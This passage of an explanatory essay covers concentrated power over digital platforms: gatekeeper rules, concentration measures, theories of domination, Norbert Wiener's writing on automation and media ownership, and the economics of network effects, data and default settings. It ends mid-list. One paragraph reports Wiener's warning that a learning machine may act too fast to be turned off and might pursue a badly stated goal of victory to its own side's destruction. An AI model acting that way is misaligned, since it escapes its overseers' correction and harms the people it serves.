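# Concentrated power over digital platforms and advanced AI

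## What is a digital platform, and what kinds of power does it give?

A digital platform is an online service that connects groups of users, such as buyers and sellers, and sets the rules for how they interact. Search engines, marketplaces, app stores and social networks are all platforms. A few companies run the largest ones, including Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. People who worry about these companies describe a concentration of power, in which a few people or organisations can make decisions that affect many others, with few checks on them. Others think this worry is exaggerated, or are more concerned about the power of governments than of companies.

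A hypothetical shop with five employees that sells walking boots online illustrates most of the dispute. Half its customers find it through Google. Most of the others buy through Amazon's marketplace, which takes a fee on each sale. The shop keeps its website, stock records and customer files on servers rented from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Nobody at the shop works for any of these companies, but a change in Google's ranking formula can halve its visitors, a higher marketplace fee reduces its profit margin, and an outage at Azure closes it for the day.

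For the boot shop, Google and Amazon are gatekeepers, firms that others must go through to reach their customers or audience. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) defines a gatekeeper more narrowly, as a company that has a significant impact on the EU market, runs a service that is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and holds an entrenched and durable position or can be expected to hold one soon. The Act presumes that a company has a significant impact if it offers the service in at least three member states and has either yearly EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years in a row or a market value of at least €75 billion. It presumes that the service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and that the company's position is entrenched and durable if the service has met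 both user thresholds for three years.

Cloud services fit this scheme awkwardly. They mostly rent out storage and computing, though they also offer customers other firms' software. Kirkwood explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud Markets* (2026) that their individual users are hard to count because they sell largely through contracts with businesses. The Act lets the European Commission designate a company that falls short of the numerical thresholds, and on 8 December 2026 the Commission used this power to name Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Azure the first gatekeepers for cloud computing. According to Kirkwood, its reasons included market positions nearly two decades old and proprietary technical features that make it hard for customers to leave.

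The boot shop stays on Amazon because the buyers are there, and the buyers come because the sellers are there. This is a network effect, the rise in a service's value to each user as more people use it. The effect is direct on a social network, where people join to reach one another, and indirect in a marketplace, where buyers benefit from other buyers only because they attract sellers. In *Digital Platforms and Concentration* (2018), edited by Guy Rolnik, the economist Justus Haucap points out that Google's search engine has no significant direct network effect, because people searching are not directly affected by how many others search. Network effects can tip a market towards one or two firms, but do not always do so.

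### Four kinds of power

The legal scholar Lina Khan, in the Rolnik volume, describes how Amazon disabled the buttons customers used to buy publishers' books in order to extract better terms from the publishers. Executives also described adjusting the company's algorithms during negotiations to remind publishers that Amazon could sink their sales. The dispute involved power over the terms of trade, access to a sales channel, and what shoppers saw. A firm can hold one of these powers without the others, and we may learn little about one from evidence about another, even though people group them together as "platform power".

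Economists call power over prices and terms market power. A firm has it when it can raise prices or worsen terms without losing so many customers that the change is unprofitable. A marketplace might raise its fees, for example. Where users pay nothing, worse terms can mean more advertising or more collection of personal data. A price rise alone does not prove market power, though. Khan reports that Facebook's average price per advertisement rose by 43 percent in a single quarter, but advertisers may pay more because the advertisements work better. A firm can also have market power without having other kinds of power. The maker of a popular boot may be able to charge ten percent more and keep most of its buyers, even if it cannot stop shops from stocking other boots, does not supply anyone's news, and has no access to government ministers.

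Infrastructural power is control over access to a service that others cannot do without, and it comes from running that service. A company typically uses it to exclude others. For example, Google once removed a privacy app called Disconnect from its Android app store, as the competition lawyers Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke note in the Rolnik collection. A company can do this without raising prices. It can even compete hard on price for new customers while its existing customers are stuck because they built their systems around its software.

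Experts disagree about how far sellers "cannot do without" a platform. Haucap says in the same collection that opening a second, third or fourth online store is relatively easy, certainly compared with opening more physical shops. Khan answers that the other stores add little because the customers are elsewhere; by her figures, 55 percent of online shopping searches in 2018 began on Amazon. Both claims can be true, because the boot shop can open a second online store within days and still depend on the first for the sales that pay its rent.

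Platforms have power over what people see because they rank, recommend, hide and remove content. This power determines whether the shop's boots appear on the first page of results or the fifth. It also has a political side, because it determines who reads a newspaper's story. Prat (2018), in *Media Power*, defines a media organisation's power as its ability to make voters decide differently than they would have if its reporting had been unbiased. An organisation can have this power without being able to raise prices. A free news app with a dozen close rivals would lose users if it began to charge, yet it may be some users' only source of news.

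Power over lawmakers is the ability to shape the rules through lobbying, campaign money, or a government's reliance on a firm's goodwill. A business doesn't have to be large to have it. Thousands of small farms, none of which can affect the price of wheat, can win favorable treatment from a parliament if they have an effective association. Opponents of platforms lobby too, and Haucap remarks in the Rolnik volume that quite a few advocates of platform regulation have an interest in limiting competition in their own trades.

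However, market power does seem to make lobbying more attractive. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2025) explains why. Suppose ten competing firms win a regulation that lowers their costs. They undercut one another until much of the gain goes to their customers, so the lobbying was hardly worth the expense. If the firms merge, they can stop undercutting and keep the gain. Using two decades of data on mergers among companies registered with the US securities regulator, Cowgill and colleagues found that lobbying spending by the merging firms rose by 15 to 35 percent, or $70,000 to $180,000 a year for a typical firm. Trade associations also lobbied more. The evidence for an increase in campaign contributions was weaker. The study covers many industries, not platforms in particular, and it measures spending on influence without showing that the money changed any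 law.

### How economists measure concentration

The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Take each firm's market share in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

In a market where one firm has 90 percent and two others have 5 percent each, the index is 90² + 5² + 5² = 8,100 + 25 + 25 = 8,150. With four equal firms, it is 4 × 25² = 2,500. A market with only one firm scores the maximum, 10,000. Squaring the shares is meant to give big firms much more weight than small ones, so the two small firms in the first market add only 50 points together. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, about 1.2 for the first market and 4 for the second.

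According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, American competition authorities consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800. In a highly concentrated market, they presume that a merger that adds more than 100 points is likely to enhance market power. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' percentage shares, so a merger between two of the four equal firms would add 2 × 25 × 25 = 1,250 points. If the two 5 percent firms competing with the 90 percent firm merged, the index would rise by 50 points and the presumption would not apply. This seems sensible, since the largest firm might then face a slightly stronger rival.

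Google's market share depends on how the market is defined. In Rolnik's collection, Haucap objects that people look for a book, a hotel or sports shoes rather than for "general search", and that they can also go to Amazon or Booking for those. If these sites count as rivals, Google's share is smaller. Economists usually settle such questions by observing who leaves when the price rises, but they cannot do so here because Google charges searchers nothing.

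The index is also a poor measure of dependence, because a customer whose systems run on one provider isn't helped by the existence of others when that provider fails. By Kirkwood's figures, AWS has about 28 percent of the world cloud market, Azure 21 and Google 14. The squares of these shares add up to 1,421, and if many small providers share the rest they add little, so the market would count as only moderately concentrated. Yet a global Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November 2026 disrupted government services, healthcare, schools, policing and industry.

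The index is an even worse measure of political power, because it records market shares and political power depends on other things. Andrea Prat shows this with an invented country of 20 million people in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*. The country has two television channels, two newspapers and two online news sources. Ten million people watch only the first channel, for an hour a week. Another five million spend an hour on the second channel and an hour on the first newspaper. The last five million spend an hour each on the second channel, the second newspaper and both online sources. Prat's alternative measure, the attention share, is the fraction of each person's news time that a source takes up, averaged over the whole population. The last column gives each source's attention share.

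| News source | Audience | Share within its medium | Attention share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television channel 1 | 10 million | 50% | 50% |
| Television channel 2 | 10 million | 50% | 18.75% |
| Newspaper 1 | 5 million | 50% | 12.5% |
| Newspaper 2 | 5 million | 50% | 6.25% |
| Online source 1 | 5 million | 50% | 6.25% |
| Online source 2 | 5 million | 50% | 6.25% |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 5,000 within each medium, so it does not distinguish the first channel from the other outlets, even though half the population gets its news about government only from that channel. If a newspaper buys a television news channel, one owner then controls two sources of news, but the index may not change in either market because the two barely compete for customers. A firm can also score 10,000 by holding the entire market for an obscure valve, yet have no influence on how anyone votes.

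### Domination and interference

Suppose Google has never demoted the boot shop and Amazon has never suspended its account. Whether the shop still has grounds for complaint depends on what freedom means. On a common view, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. Philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) think this view leaves out domination, which is being subject to someone else's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not they use it.

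The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives their standard example, a slave whose well-meaning master leaves him alone. If freedom is just the absence of interference, this slave is largely free, and he becomes freer as he learns to keep his master happy. Many people find that absurd. The philosopher Philip Pettit therefore holds that people are free to the extent that no one has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis".

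A seller is less dominated than a slave because it can close its account, but it may also try to stay on the good side of whoever has power over it. Khan, in the Rolnik volume, cites a European Commission study in which many business users of platforms reported that they try to avoid any conflict with the platforms, for fear of the effect on their business. A count of suspended accounts would not include these firms, even though the platforms' power affects how they behave.

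The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two republican views of what would make such power non-arbitrary. On one view, effective rules known to everyone must reliably control it. On the other, the people subject to it must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. Published ranking rules and an independent appeal might satisfy the first view, but on the second it would still matter what say the shop had in writing the rules.

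Critics since William Paley in 1785 have suspected that "domination" is only an obscure name for insecurity, the chance that someone will interfere. Pettit replies that a very kind master is still a master, even though he is unlikely to interfere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) discusses another problem, called "cheap domination". Any group of people could in principle gang up on anyone, so if the bare possibility is enough, everybody dominates everybody and the complaint loses its point. The usual answer is to count only groups that have organised to act together or are ready to. A platform company obviously counts as such a group, but it is harder to establish that its power is unchecked, because rivals, courts and departing customers all check it to some extent.

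The republican tradition also distinguishes domination by private parties from domination by the state. The distinction matters for remedies because an agency strong enough to discipline Amazon is itself powerful, and the boot shop may have no more control over the agency than it has over Amazon.

### Societal and catastrophic risk

People who warn of concentrated power have quite different outcomes in mind. A societal risk, as used here, is a gradual loss of freedom or accountability. For example, sellers stop objecting to new fees, editors write to suit the ranking formula, and legislators hear mainly from the companies they are supposed to regulate. This can happen without anyone planning it, and elections, courts or new competitors may still reverse it. A catastrophic risk is lasting control by a few, in which a person, company or government gains so much power that everyone else loses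 the means of taking it back.

The two risks require different evidence. Researchers can study the gradual kind through fees, rankings and lobbying records. Lasting control through a digital platform has no precedent, so the case for taking it seriously depends on arguments about what future technology would allow and how much weight to give a small chance of something irreversible. A 35 percent rise in lobbying is not evidence that a company could take over a state. The risks are partly connected, though, because a country whose press and courts have slowly weakened is less able to resist a takeover.

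The questions are which of the four powers a few organisations really hold, what harm results, and whether AI changes the answers. AI is already relevant to the boot shop's case. According to Kirkwood's account of the cloud decision, the Commission argued that large investments in AI services are reinforcing the features of AWS and Azure that make customers depend on them.

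## What did Norbert Wiener say about automation and power?

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), an American mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), warned in the 1940s that computers could make powerful people more powerful. He founded cybernetics, his name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Digital platforms did not exist then, and the businesses he had in mind were car makers, newspapers and radio stations. He made two independent arguments, one about the people who own machines and the other about the people who own the means of communication.

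### Aiming at aircraft

During the Second World War, Wiener worked with the engineer Julian Bigelow on anti-aircraft guns. Aircraft had become so fast that a gunner had to aim well ahead of them. If a shell takes ten seconds to arrive and the plane flies at 100 metres a second, the plane will have moved a kilometre. Wiener (1948) explains in *Cybernetics* that the simplest method is to assume the plane will keep flying in a straight line, but the pilot will probably swerve once the first shell has burst.

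The pilot can change course only within limits. Too sharp a turn would knock him unconscious or break up the plane, the controls take time to change its course, and a man under fire tends to do what he practised in training. The next few seconds of the flight therefore depend partly on the last few, so a machine can estimate where the plane will go. The kind of predictor Wiener describes does this by performing a calculation on the plane's recent path, and records of many earlier flights determine which calculation it uses.

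The work also drew Wiener's attention to feedback, in which a system measures the gap between what it is doing and what it should be doing, then corrects itself. A ship's steering engine works this way. If the correction is too strong, the rudder overshoots to one side and then further to the other, until the mechanism breaks down. Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether people ever fail like this. Rosenblueth described purpose tremor, in which a patient reaching for a pencil overshoots and the hand begins to swing uncontrollably. Wiener concluded that some of the same principles apply to nerves and machines.

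Feedback can also give a system homeostasis, the ability to stay stable by correcting for disturbances. Wiener later argued that large societies mostly lack this ability.

### What machines would do to the value of work

Wiener realised that a computer could run a factory, because its inputs could come from thermometers and photoelectric cells instead of typed numbers, and its outputs could drive motors instead of a printer. In 1947 he thought the arrival of the automatic factory depended only on when people would be willing to put as much engineering effort into it as they had put into radar.

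Wiener saw good as well as harm in automation. Machines might relieve people of "menial and disagreeable tasks", but he said he did not know whether that would be good for humanity. He was sure only that it should not be judged by the money saved. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book for general readers, Wiener (1950) added that an end to repetitive factory work might give people the leisure they need for a full cultural life, but might also give them more of the radio programming he disliked.

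The harm would come through competition. If a control machine costs $5,000, lasts five years and does the work of one inspector, the inspection costs $1,000 a year before power and repairs. An inspector who asks for more will lose the job, and if that is too little to live on, nobody can make a living as an inspector. Wiener compared such machines to slaves, because workers who compete with slave labour have to accept its conditions.

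Wiener argued that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, because an American labourer could not live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He expected a second one to devalue the brain, at least for simple and routine decisions. The average person would then have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy", though skilled scientists and administrators might survive, as some skilled carpenters had survived the first revolution.

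Wiener describes how an automated car factory might work. Instruments send readings on each part, a computer compares them with its instructions, and motors move the tools. The machine also samples the products for quality and does most of the bookkeeping, so clerks are as exposed to replacement as assembly workers. He expected a few kinds of work to escape automation, such as running a corner grocery, which is too small to pay for the equipment, and farm work, which involves too much ground and too many kinds of weather. He thought the cost would not protect workers at larger firms for long, because a computer good enough for factory control would cost only a few thousand dollars once manufacturers made it in moderate numbers.

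Wiener estimated that the new machines would take ten to twenty years to establish themselves, or less than five if there was another major war. They would then cause unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke".

This did not happen in his lifetime or soon after. American unemployment was about 5 percent in 1964, the year he died, and about 3.5 percent in 1969, compared with roughly 25 percent at the worst point of the 1930s. In the preface to *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener nevertheless wrote, without giving figures, that unemployment caused by automation was "no longer conjectural".

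I think Wiener's argument is weak where it moves from the value of a task to the value of the person who does it. A machine that inspects cheaply lowers the value of inspecting, but the inspector becomes worthless to employers only if they wouldn't pay the inspector to do anything else. Cheaper cars also leave buyers with money to spend on other things, which somebody has to make. Wiener admitted that the timing was an economic matter on which he was not an expert.

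The argument would be stronger for a machine that could do nearly everything people are paid for, but the machines of the 1950s were far less capable.

### Artificial limbs and hearing gloves

Wiener also worked on machines that would restore lost abilities. An ordinary artificial leg supports its wearer but gives no feeling of where it is, so people walk unsteadily on rough ground. Wiener proposed putting pressure gauges in the joints and the sole to drive small vibrators on healthy skin. With practice, the wearer would learn to feel the leg's position. By the 1960s, engineers in Russia had made artificial hands that picked up electrical signals from the muscles left in the forearm. Wiener reports that some amputees had gone back to work with them.

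At MIT, Wiener and his colleagues tried to let deaf people feel speech. Their apparatus divided sound into frequency bands and turned each band into a vibration. Five bands, for example, could go to the thumb and four fingers of one hand. The best early result was six errors in eighty trials with a vocabulary of twelve words. Guessing would have produced about 73 errors, so the words were recognizable by touch, but the vocabulary was much too small for conversation. By 1954 the project had been nearly idle for two years.

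Wiener writes that the same class of machines can help the disabled and also give "new and potentially dangerous powers to the already powerful". A circuit that reads a muscle signal and moves a prosthetic hand differs little from one that reads a gauge and moves a factory tool. The important differences are who has the machine and what they want it for.

### Markets and the means of communication

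The last chapter of the 1948 book is about owners of newspapers, radio stations and other media, and its argument does not depend on the forecast about jobs. Wiener begins with the idea that communication holds any organism or community together. A beehive acts as a unit because the bees exchange signals, even though no nerves connect them. A human community likewise extends only as far as information travels effectively.

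He then asks what keeps a community stable. He rejects the belief, held by many Americans, that free competition does this because everyone who tries to buy low and sell high helps to bring prices to a steady level that serves the common good. His argument relies on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had recently developed. Wiener took from them the point that games with three or more players often have no stable outcome, because players gain by forming coalitions and then gain again by deserting them.

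Wiener concluded that the market has "no homeostasis whatever", because he thought business, politics and war were like a game in which the players can keep changing sides. Suppose three dealers can make $90 between them, and any two can shut out the third. A and B agree to take $45 each. C, who would get nothing, offers A $50 to change sides and keeps $40. B now has nothing and makes C a better offer. This can go on forever, because any dealer who is getting something can be dropped by the other two, who then share the money.

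That claim goes too far, because when dealers who have agreed to keep prices high betray one another, prices fall and their customers benefit. A defender of free markets would say that this is how competition is supposed to work. Prices for buyers can stay fairly steady even when relations among sellers are unstable, and Wiener does not distinguish between the two. He cites booms and slumps, dictatorships, revolutions and wars as evidence of instability, but countries without free markets have had most of these too.

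Wiener's own view of social science also counts against the sweeping claim that markets never stabilise. He thought social statistics cover too short a period, because conditions keep changing. For example, figures for the steel industry before and after the introduction of a major new process do not describe the same industry. If so, such statistics can hardly support the claim.

Wiener called the perfectly clever and ruthless player an abstraction. Real societies contain what he called knaves and fools, and the fools are predictable. Radio ratings, straw polls and opinion surveys help the knaves find out which statements will sell a cigarette or a candidate. He added that nobody is entirely a fool, and that most people are reasonably intelligent about what they can see for themselves and reasonably generous towards suffering in front of them.

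This is why he thought small communities do better. In a village, a man who keeps cheating his neighbours meets their disapproval everywhere and may eventually have to leave. This disapproval works as feedback, but in a large society rich and powerful people can escape it. Wealth protects them from hunger, while privacy and anonymity protect them from public opinion. Libel law and ownership of the media protect them from criticism. Wiener considered control of the means of communication the most important of these destabilising factors, because people in a society too large for them all to meet depend on the media to learn that something is wrong.

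He described three constrictions on those means:

- **Profit.** More profitable media drive out less profitable ones. A country newspaper could still send its own reporters to collect village gossip, but it bought its national news and political opinions ready-made. A book that would not earn money probably never reached the printer.
- **Ownership.** The media belong to a small class of wealthy people and so tend to express that class's opinions. Radio stations depended on advertisers, and even bishops and college presidents had to seek money from those who had it.
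- **Ambition.** Because the media are a route to political and personal power, they attract people who want power.

Testing each of Wiener's constrictions requires different evidence. Counting independent newspapers would test the claim about profit, and comparing what differently owned papers print would test the claim about ownership. The claim about ambition is the hardest to test, since people seldom say that they bought a newspaper to gain power. Wiener offered examples but no measurements. Prat's attention share, which is based on the time people spend on news, would have let him show how much any one owner mattered.

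The ambition argument is also the closest he came to supporting his best-known remark about power, that it is always concentrated "in the hands of the most unscrupulous". He put this in brackets in the introduction and did not defend it. The most unscrupulous need not always win, even though positions of power may well attract ambitious people and a large society may let them escape disapproval. Wiener's own experience suggests that they don't, since by 1954 he had attended two large meetings with business managers and was delighted to find many of them aware of the social dangers of automation.

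Wiener did not need this remark to make his point. On the republican view of freedom, an owner's unchecked power over what a country reads is objectionable even if the owner is decent. Wiener's case that large societies lack checks is therefore more useful than his guess about who ends up in charge. The guess also made him doubt remedies. He compared reformers to mice planning to bell the cat, and asked who would keep ruthless people from regaining any power that the reformers took away.

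### Dubarle's governing machine

On 28 December 1948 the French newspaper *Le Monde* published a review of *Cybernetics* by Father Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and philosopher. In *La machine à gouverner*, Triclot (2010) calls the review the first account devoted to the new science. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, which would collect information about production, markets and public opinion and predict what was most likely to happen next. He cited the anti-aircraft predictor as a precedent. Like a pilot under fire, a population is hard to predict exactly but may behave regularly enough for a machine to estimate its course.

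Wiener quotes Dubarle's review at length. Dubarle treated politics as a game in which the machine makes the state the best-informed player. The state could then offer everyone else a choice between immediate ruin and planned cooperation, and would not need violence to get its way. In *What is an internet?*, Nemenyi (2019) finds a related idea in Wiener's own work, that control goes to whichever network has more information about its opponent than the opponent has about it.

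Dubarle did not expect the machine soon, because it would need an enormous amount of information and human affairs are a game whose rules change as people play. The Gallup poll had just failed to predict the 1948 American presidential election. He thought predictions could become stable only if most people were either ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit or willing to leave their decisions to a few people with arbitrary privileges. Dubarle feared a world state in which the average person's happiness depended on injustice.

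Wiener replied that he feared "a human being or a block of human beings" would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. The machine itself did not frighten him, because it was far too crude to take control of humanity. He also warned that leaders might manage people by methods as narrow as a machine's, whether or not they used one. He thought both sides in the Cold War were already doing this, through groups of officials who applied game theory to military planning and propaganda. He extended the point to corporations, armies and government offices, which he regarded as machines with people for parts.

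Both of Wiener's arguments apply to the governing machine. The value of owning it would lie in what it revealed about the public. Opinion surveys already gave advertisers and political parties a little of this knowledge. Wiener's reply is also partly hopeful, because he believed that people are too varied for a machine to predict well. This protection weakens if machines improve or people become easier to predict.

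*God and Golem, Inc.* gives another reason why rulers and employers might want such machines. Some people who seek power are impatient with human subordinates, who are unreliable and sometimes object. Wiener writes that a machine will not reprove its owner "even to the extent of a questioning glance". An official can also blame the machine for a disastrous decision. A ruler who needs thousands of clerks and soldiers has to keep their cooperation. If machines did their work, the ruler would depend on them less, even if they all found other jobs.

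The philosopher Hans Jonas questioned the cybernetic idea of purpose in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953). Wiener, Rosenblueth and Bigelow had described some feedback-guided machines, such as a target-seeking torpedo, as purposeful. Jonas objected that a machine can serve a purpose without having one. Only the people who fired the torpedo want to sink the ship. An animal has purposes of its own because it has needs and must act to stay alive. Jonas's distinction fits Wiener's reply to Dubarle rather well, since it directs attention from the machine to the people whose purposes the machine serves.

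The owners of a learning machine may not be able to control it. In a chapter added to *Cybernetics* in 1961, Wiener disputed the common claim that such machines pose no new danger because we can always turn them off. To do that in time, he argued, we have to know that the danger point has come, and the machine may act too fast for us to notice. A draughts program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM could already beat him after ten to twenty hours of learning. Wiener also warned that a machine programmed to win a war would pursue whatever definition of victory it had been given, even if this meant the destruction of its own side. This could happen without the machine having any desires of its own, if its owners had stated their purpose badly.

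### What Wiener did about it

After the war an engineer at an aircraft company asked Wiener for a copy of a wartime paper that would help with guided missiles. Wiener refused, and *The Atlantic Monthly* published his letter in January 1947. He wrote that the missiles could only serve to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb had put unlimited power into the hands of those they trusted least. He knew that the company could get the paper from the government, and he called his refusal a protest. He added that he did not expect to publish any more work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

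Wiener did not think that refusals would stop the science. He argued that the new techniques "belong to the age", and that if people like him suppressed them, the work would pass to the most irresponsible and corrupt engineers. Much the same argument has returned in disputes over advanced AI. Wiener wanted instead to explain the work to a large public and to keep his own research in fields far from war and exploitation, such as physiology. In 1947 he saw only "a very slight hope" that the good would outweigh the contribution to concentrated power. He wrote one explanation for the public, *The Machine Age* (1949), at the request of *The New York Times*, which never printed it. A researcher found the essay in MIT's archives in 2012.

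Wiener also spoke to one or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations, an American trade union federation, who were sympathetic but could do little. He thought union officials knew a great deal about wages and working conditions but were unprepared for larger questions about technology. On 13 August 1949 he tried again, writing to Walter Reuther, the president of the car workers' union (*Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*). He told Reuther that a leading industrial corporation had asked him whether it should start making automatic control machinery. He had turned it down unconditionally, because he expected disastrous unemployment if existing management controlled such machinery.

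Wiener told Reuther that the union could either help make the machines and secure the profits for an organisation that worked for labour, or try to suppress the ideas altogether. He promised to support either course without payment. If the union was not interested, he would probably have to look for an employer with an honest labour policy, but he knew of none that was both honest enough to trust and strong enough to keep control of the results.

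His offer to support suppression is hard to reconcile with what he had written two years earlier, and he warned in the letter that others would soon have the same ideas. The proposal that the union should own machines follows more naturally from his argument. People whose labour is worth less because they compete with machines can still have an income if they own some of the machines. This would spread ownership without stopping the technology. However, it would not change who owned the newspapers, and if a union owned machines, its leaders might also need checking.

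Wiener's published politics became milder in the 1950s. In his introduction to a 1989 reprint of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the historian Steve Heims compares the 1950 edition with the 1954 revision. In 1950 Wiener presented the book as a protest against the inhuman use of human beings and a warning against the selfish exploitation of machines. The 1954 edition has a more philosophical theme, the effect of statistical physics on modern thought. Its ending omits most of an attack on American capitalism and anti-communism, in which Wiener had accused businessmen and military leaders of copying Soviet propaganda methods and called the FBI a political censor.

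Heims connects the change with the political climate. In 1954 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the building of the atomic bomb, faced humiliating hearings that branded him a security risk, and Heims finds it unsurprising that a publisher would want a less political book. He also notes that Wiener, though he must have agreed to the revision, was busy with other projects and took little interest in it. The political explanation is Heims's inference, and Wiener himself said he was less gloomy because of his meetings with the managers. In the 1954 edition, Wiener still predicts mass unemployment and warns that a small group could use machines to control everyone else.

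## Why do digital markets end up with a few large firms?

Economists attribute the size of digital platforms mainly to five mechanisms: network effects, high fixed costs with low marginal costs, learning from user data, switching costs and default settings, and acquisitions of potential rivals. Their importance varies by service. Direct network effects, for example, are strong in messaging but weak in search.

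### Network effects

Suppose 100 million people choose between two messaging services. Each person's benefit is the quality of the service plus 0.1 for every million users it has. The incumbent has quality 5 and 90 million users, so each user gets 5 + 9 = 14. The entrant has quality 8 but only 10 million users, so each user gets 8 + 1 = 9. A user who switches alone from the incumbent to the entrant therefore loses 5. But if everyone used the entrant, each would get 8 + 10 = 18, compared with 15 if everyone used the incumbent.

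The entrant will probably lose even the users it has, because each of them would gain 5 by leaving. Economists call this tipping. The market can also tip toward the entrant. With 65 million users on the incumbent's service and 35 million on the entrant's, both give each user 11.5, and beyond that point the entrant's better service wins. But the entrant has to get from 10 million users to 35 million while it is the worse choice for each person who joins. It might pay people to join, or start with a group who mostly want to reach one another, as Facebook did with Harvard students in 2004.

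If the two services interoperate, a user of either can message all 100 million people. The incumbent then gives each user 15 and the entrant 18, so each person gains 3 by switching, even if no one else does, and the entrant wins.

The connection has to work well, though. Suppose a contact on the other service is worth only half as much as one on the same service, perhaps because group chats and video calls don't work between the two. The incumbent then gives 5 + 9 + 0.5 = 14.5 and the entrant 8 + 1 + 4.5 = 13.5, so people stay with the incumbent. With these numbers, people have a reason to move only if a contact on the other service is worth more than 62.5 percent of a contact on the same service.

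### High fixed costs and low marginal costs

A search engine has to index the web before it can answer its first query, but each further query costs very little. Suppose a service costs $1 billion a year to run, plus 10 cents per user, and earns $20 per user from advertising. With 100 million users, it makes a profit of $990 million. With 10 million users, it loses $801 million, even if its product is just as good.

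Such a firm needs slightly more than 50 million users to break even, so a market of 100 million people can support one such firm but not quite two. These figures don't determine which firm survives, because an entrant with patient investors can run at a loss for years if it expects to replace the incumbent. The large firm's cost advantage is real, since two firms would spend $2 billion a year on work that one can do for $1 billion.

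### Learning from user data

A search engine records which results people click and uses the record to rank results for the next person who types the same words. More users therefore improve the results, and better results attract more users. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) summarises a theory by the economists Prüfer and Schottmüller that this loop alone can tip a market towards one dominant firm. In this theory, if a small rival brings out something better, the dominant firm can copy it more cheaply because it has more data, and regain its lead. Investors expect this and do not fund the rival, so the dominant firm has little need to innovate either.

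The strength of the loop depends on how quickly extra data loses its value. Klein and colleagues tested this with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. In April 2020 Cliqz ran a sample of German users' queries repeatedly through the same algorithm, using a different share of its click data each time. Human assessors then scored some of the results on a seven-point scale without knowing which search engine had produced them.

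For popular queries, quality stopped rising once Cliqz used about 20 percent of its data, and its results were about as good as Google's. Rare queries, each typed about once a week, made up 74 percent of the traffic. Their results were still improving when Cliqz used all its data, but remained well behind Google's. The experiment did not show whether more data would have let Cliqz catch up. Shortly afterwards, the company announced it was closing.

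More search data seems to bring only a small gain to a search engine as large as Microsoft's Bing. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and measured how often people clicked the top result as searches accumulated. On their fitted curve, the first 100 searches for a term raise that rate by about 3 percentage points, and the next 4,900 raise it by about another 3. They estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's overall rate from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. This estimate requires strong assumptions, including that new search terms are reasonably representative of old ones.

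The two findings are compatible, because Bing already had far more data than Cliqz. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) raised the possibility that scale matters only up to a point that any viable entrant could easily reach. Bing's results fit that suggestion, but Cliqz never reached that point for rare queries.

Other studies find that the kind of data matters as well as the amount. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) found that Amazon's forecasts of demand for a product improved as its sales history grew longer, at a diminishing rate, but barely improved when more products were added to its category. *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) used data from Yahoo and found that knowing more about each user makes a search engine learn faster from other users. Studies that only count searches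 may therefore underestimate the advantage of a firm that also tracks individual users.

A better algorithm can make up for less data. Rizzi (2025), in *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction*, models a firm that predicts something about its customers, such as what they want to buy. For large samples, the value of its data is approximately

V = S × σ² / (1 + (1/S − 1)/n)

Here σ² is how much customers vary, n is the number of past observations, and S is the share of the variation that the firm's method could explain with unlimited data. If σ² is 1, an incumbent with S = 0.5 and a million observations gets a value of almost exactly 0.5, and more data cannot raise it above 0.5. An entrant with S = 0.6 and only 100 observations gets 0.596.

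The entrant wins easily here because both firms have only one relationship to learn. A search engine has to learn about millions of rare queries, and it may have seen many of them only a handful of times. In those cases the formula is less reassuring about an entrant's chances, since an entrant with S = 0.6 and a single observation would get only about 0.36.

### Switching costs and default settings

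Switching costs are the money, time and trouble of moving to another service. If the boot shop leaves Azure, it has to move its customer files and perhaps rewrite its software. If it leaves Amazon, it loses the reviews it has collected there. Makris and Lubinski give the example of Apple, whose devices, apps and payment system fit together so closely that replacing one part is awkward.

Google spends about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones, even though users can switch in less than a minute. Allcott and colleagues ran a field experiment that helps explain what Google gets for the money.

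In March and April 2024 they recruited American desktop users through an online survey panel and installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final sample was 1,461 people, of whom about 96 percent used Google at the start. The researchers assigned them at random to different groups:

- **Choice only.** People said which search engine they wanted and got help with the setting. Only 1.2 percent of Google users chose to switch to Bing.
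- **Two weeks' pay.** Google users could earn money by using Bing for two weeks, after which they chose again. During the two weeks Bing's share was 31 percent among people offered $1, 64 percent among those offered $10, and 74 percent among those offered $25. Of the people who switched for $10, 33 percent decided to keep Bing once the money stopped.
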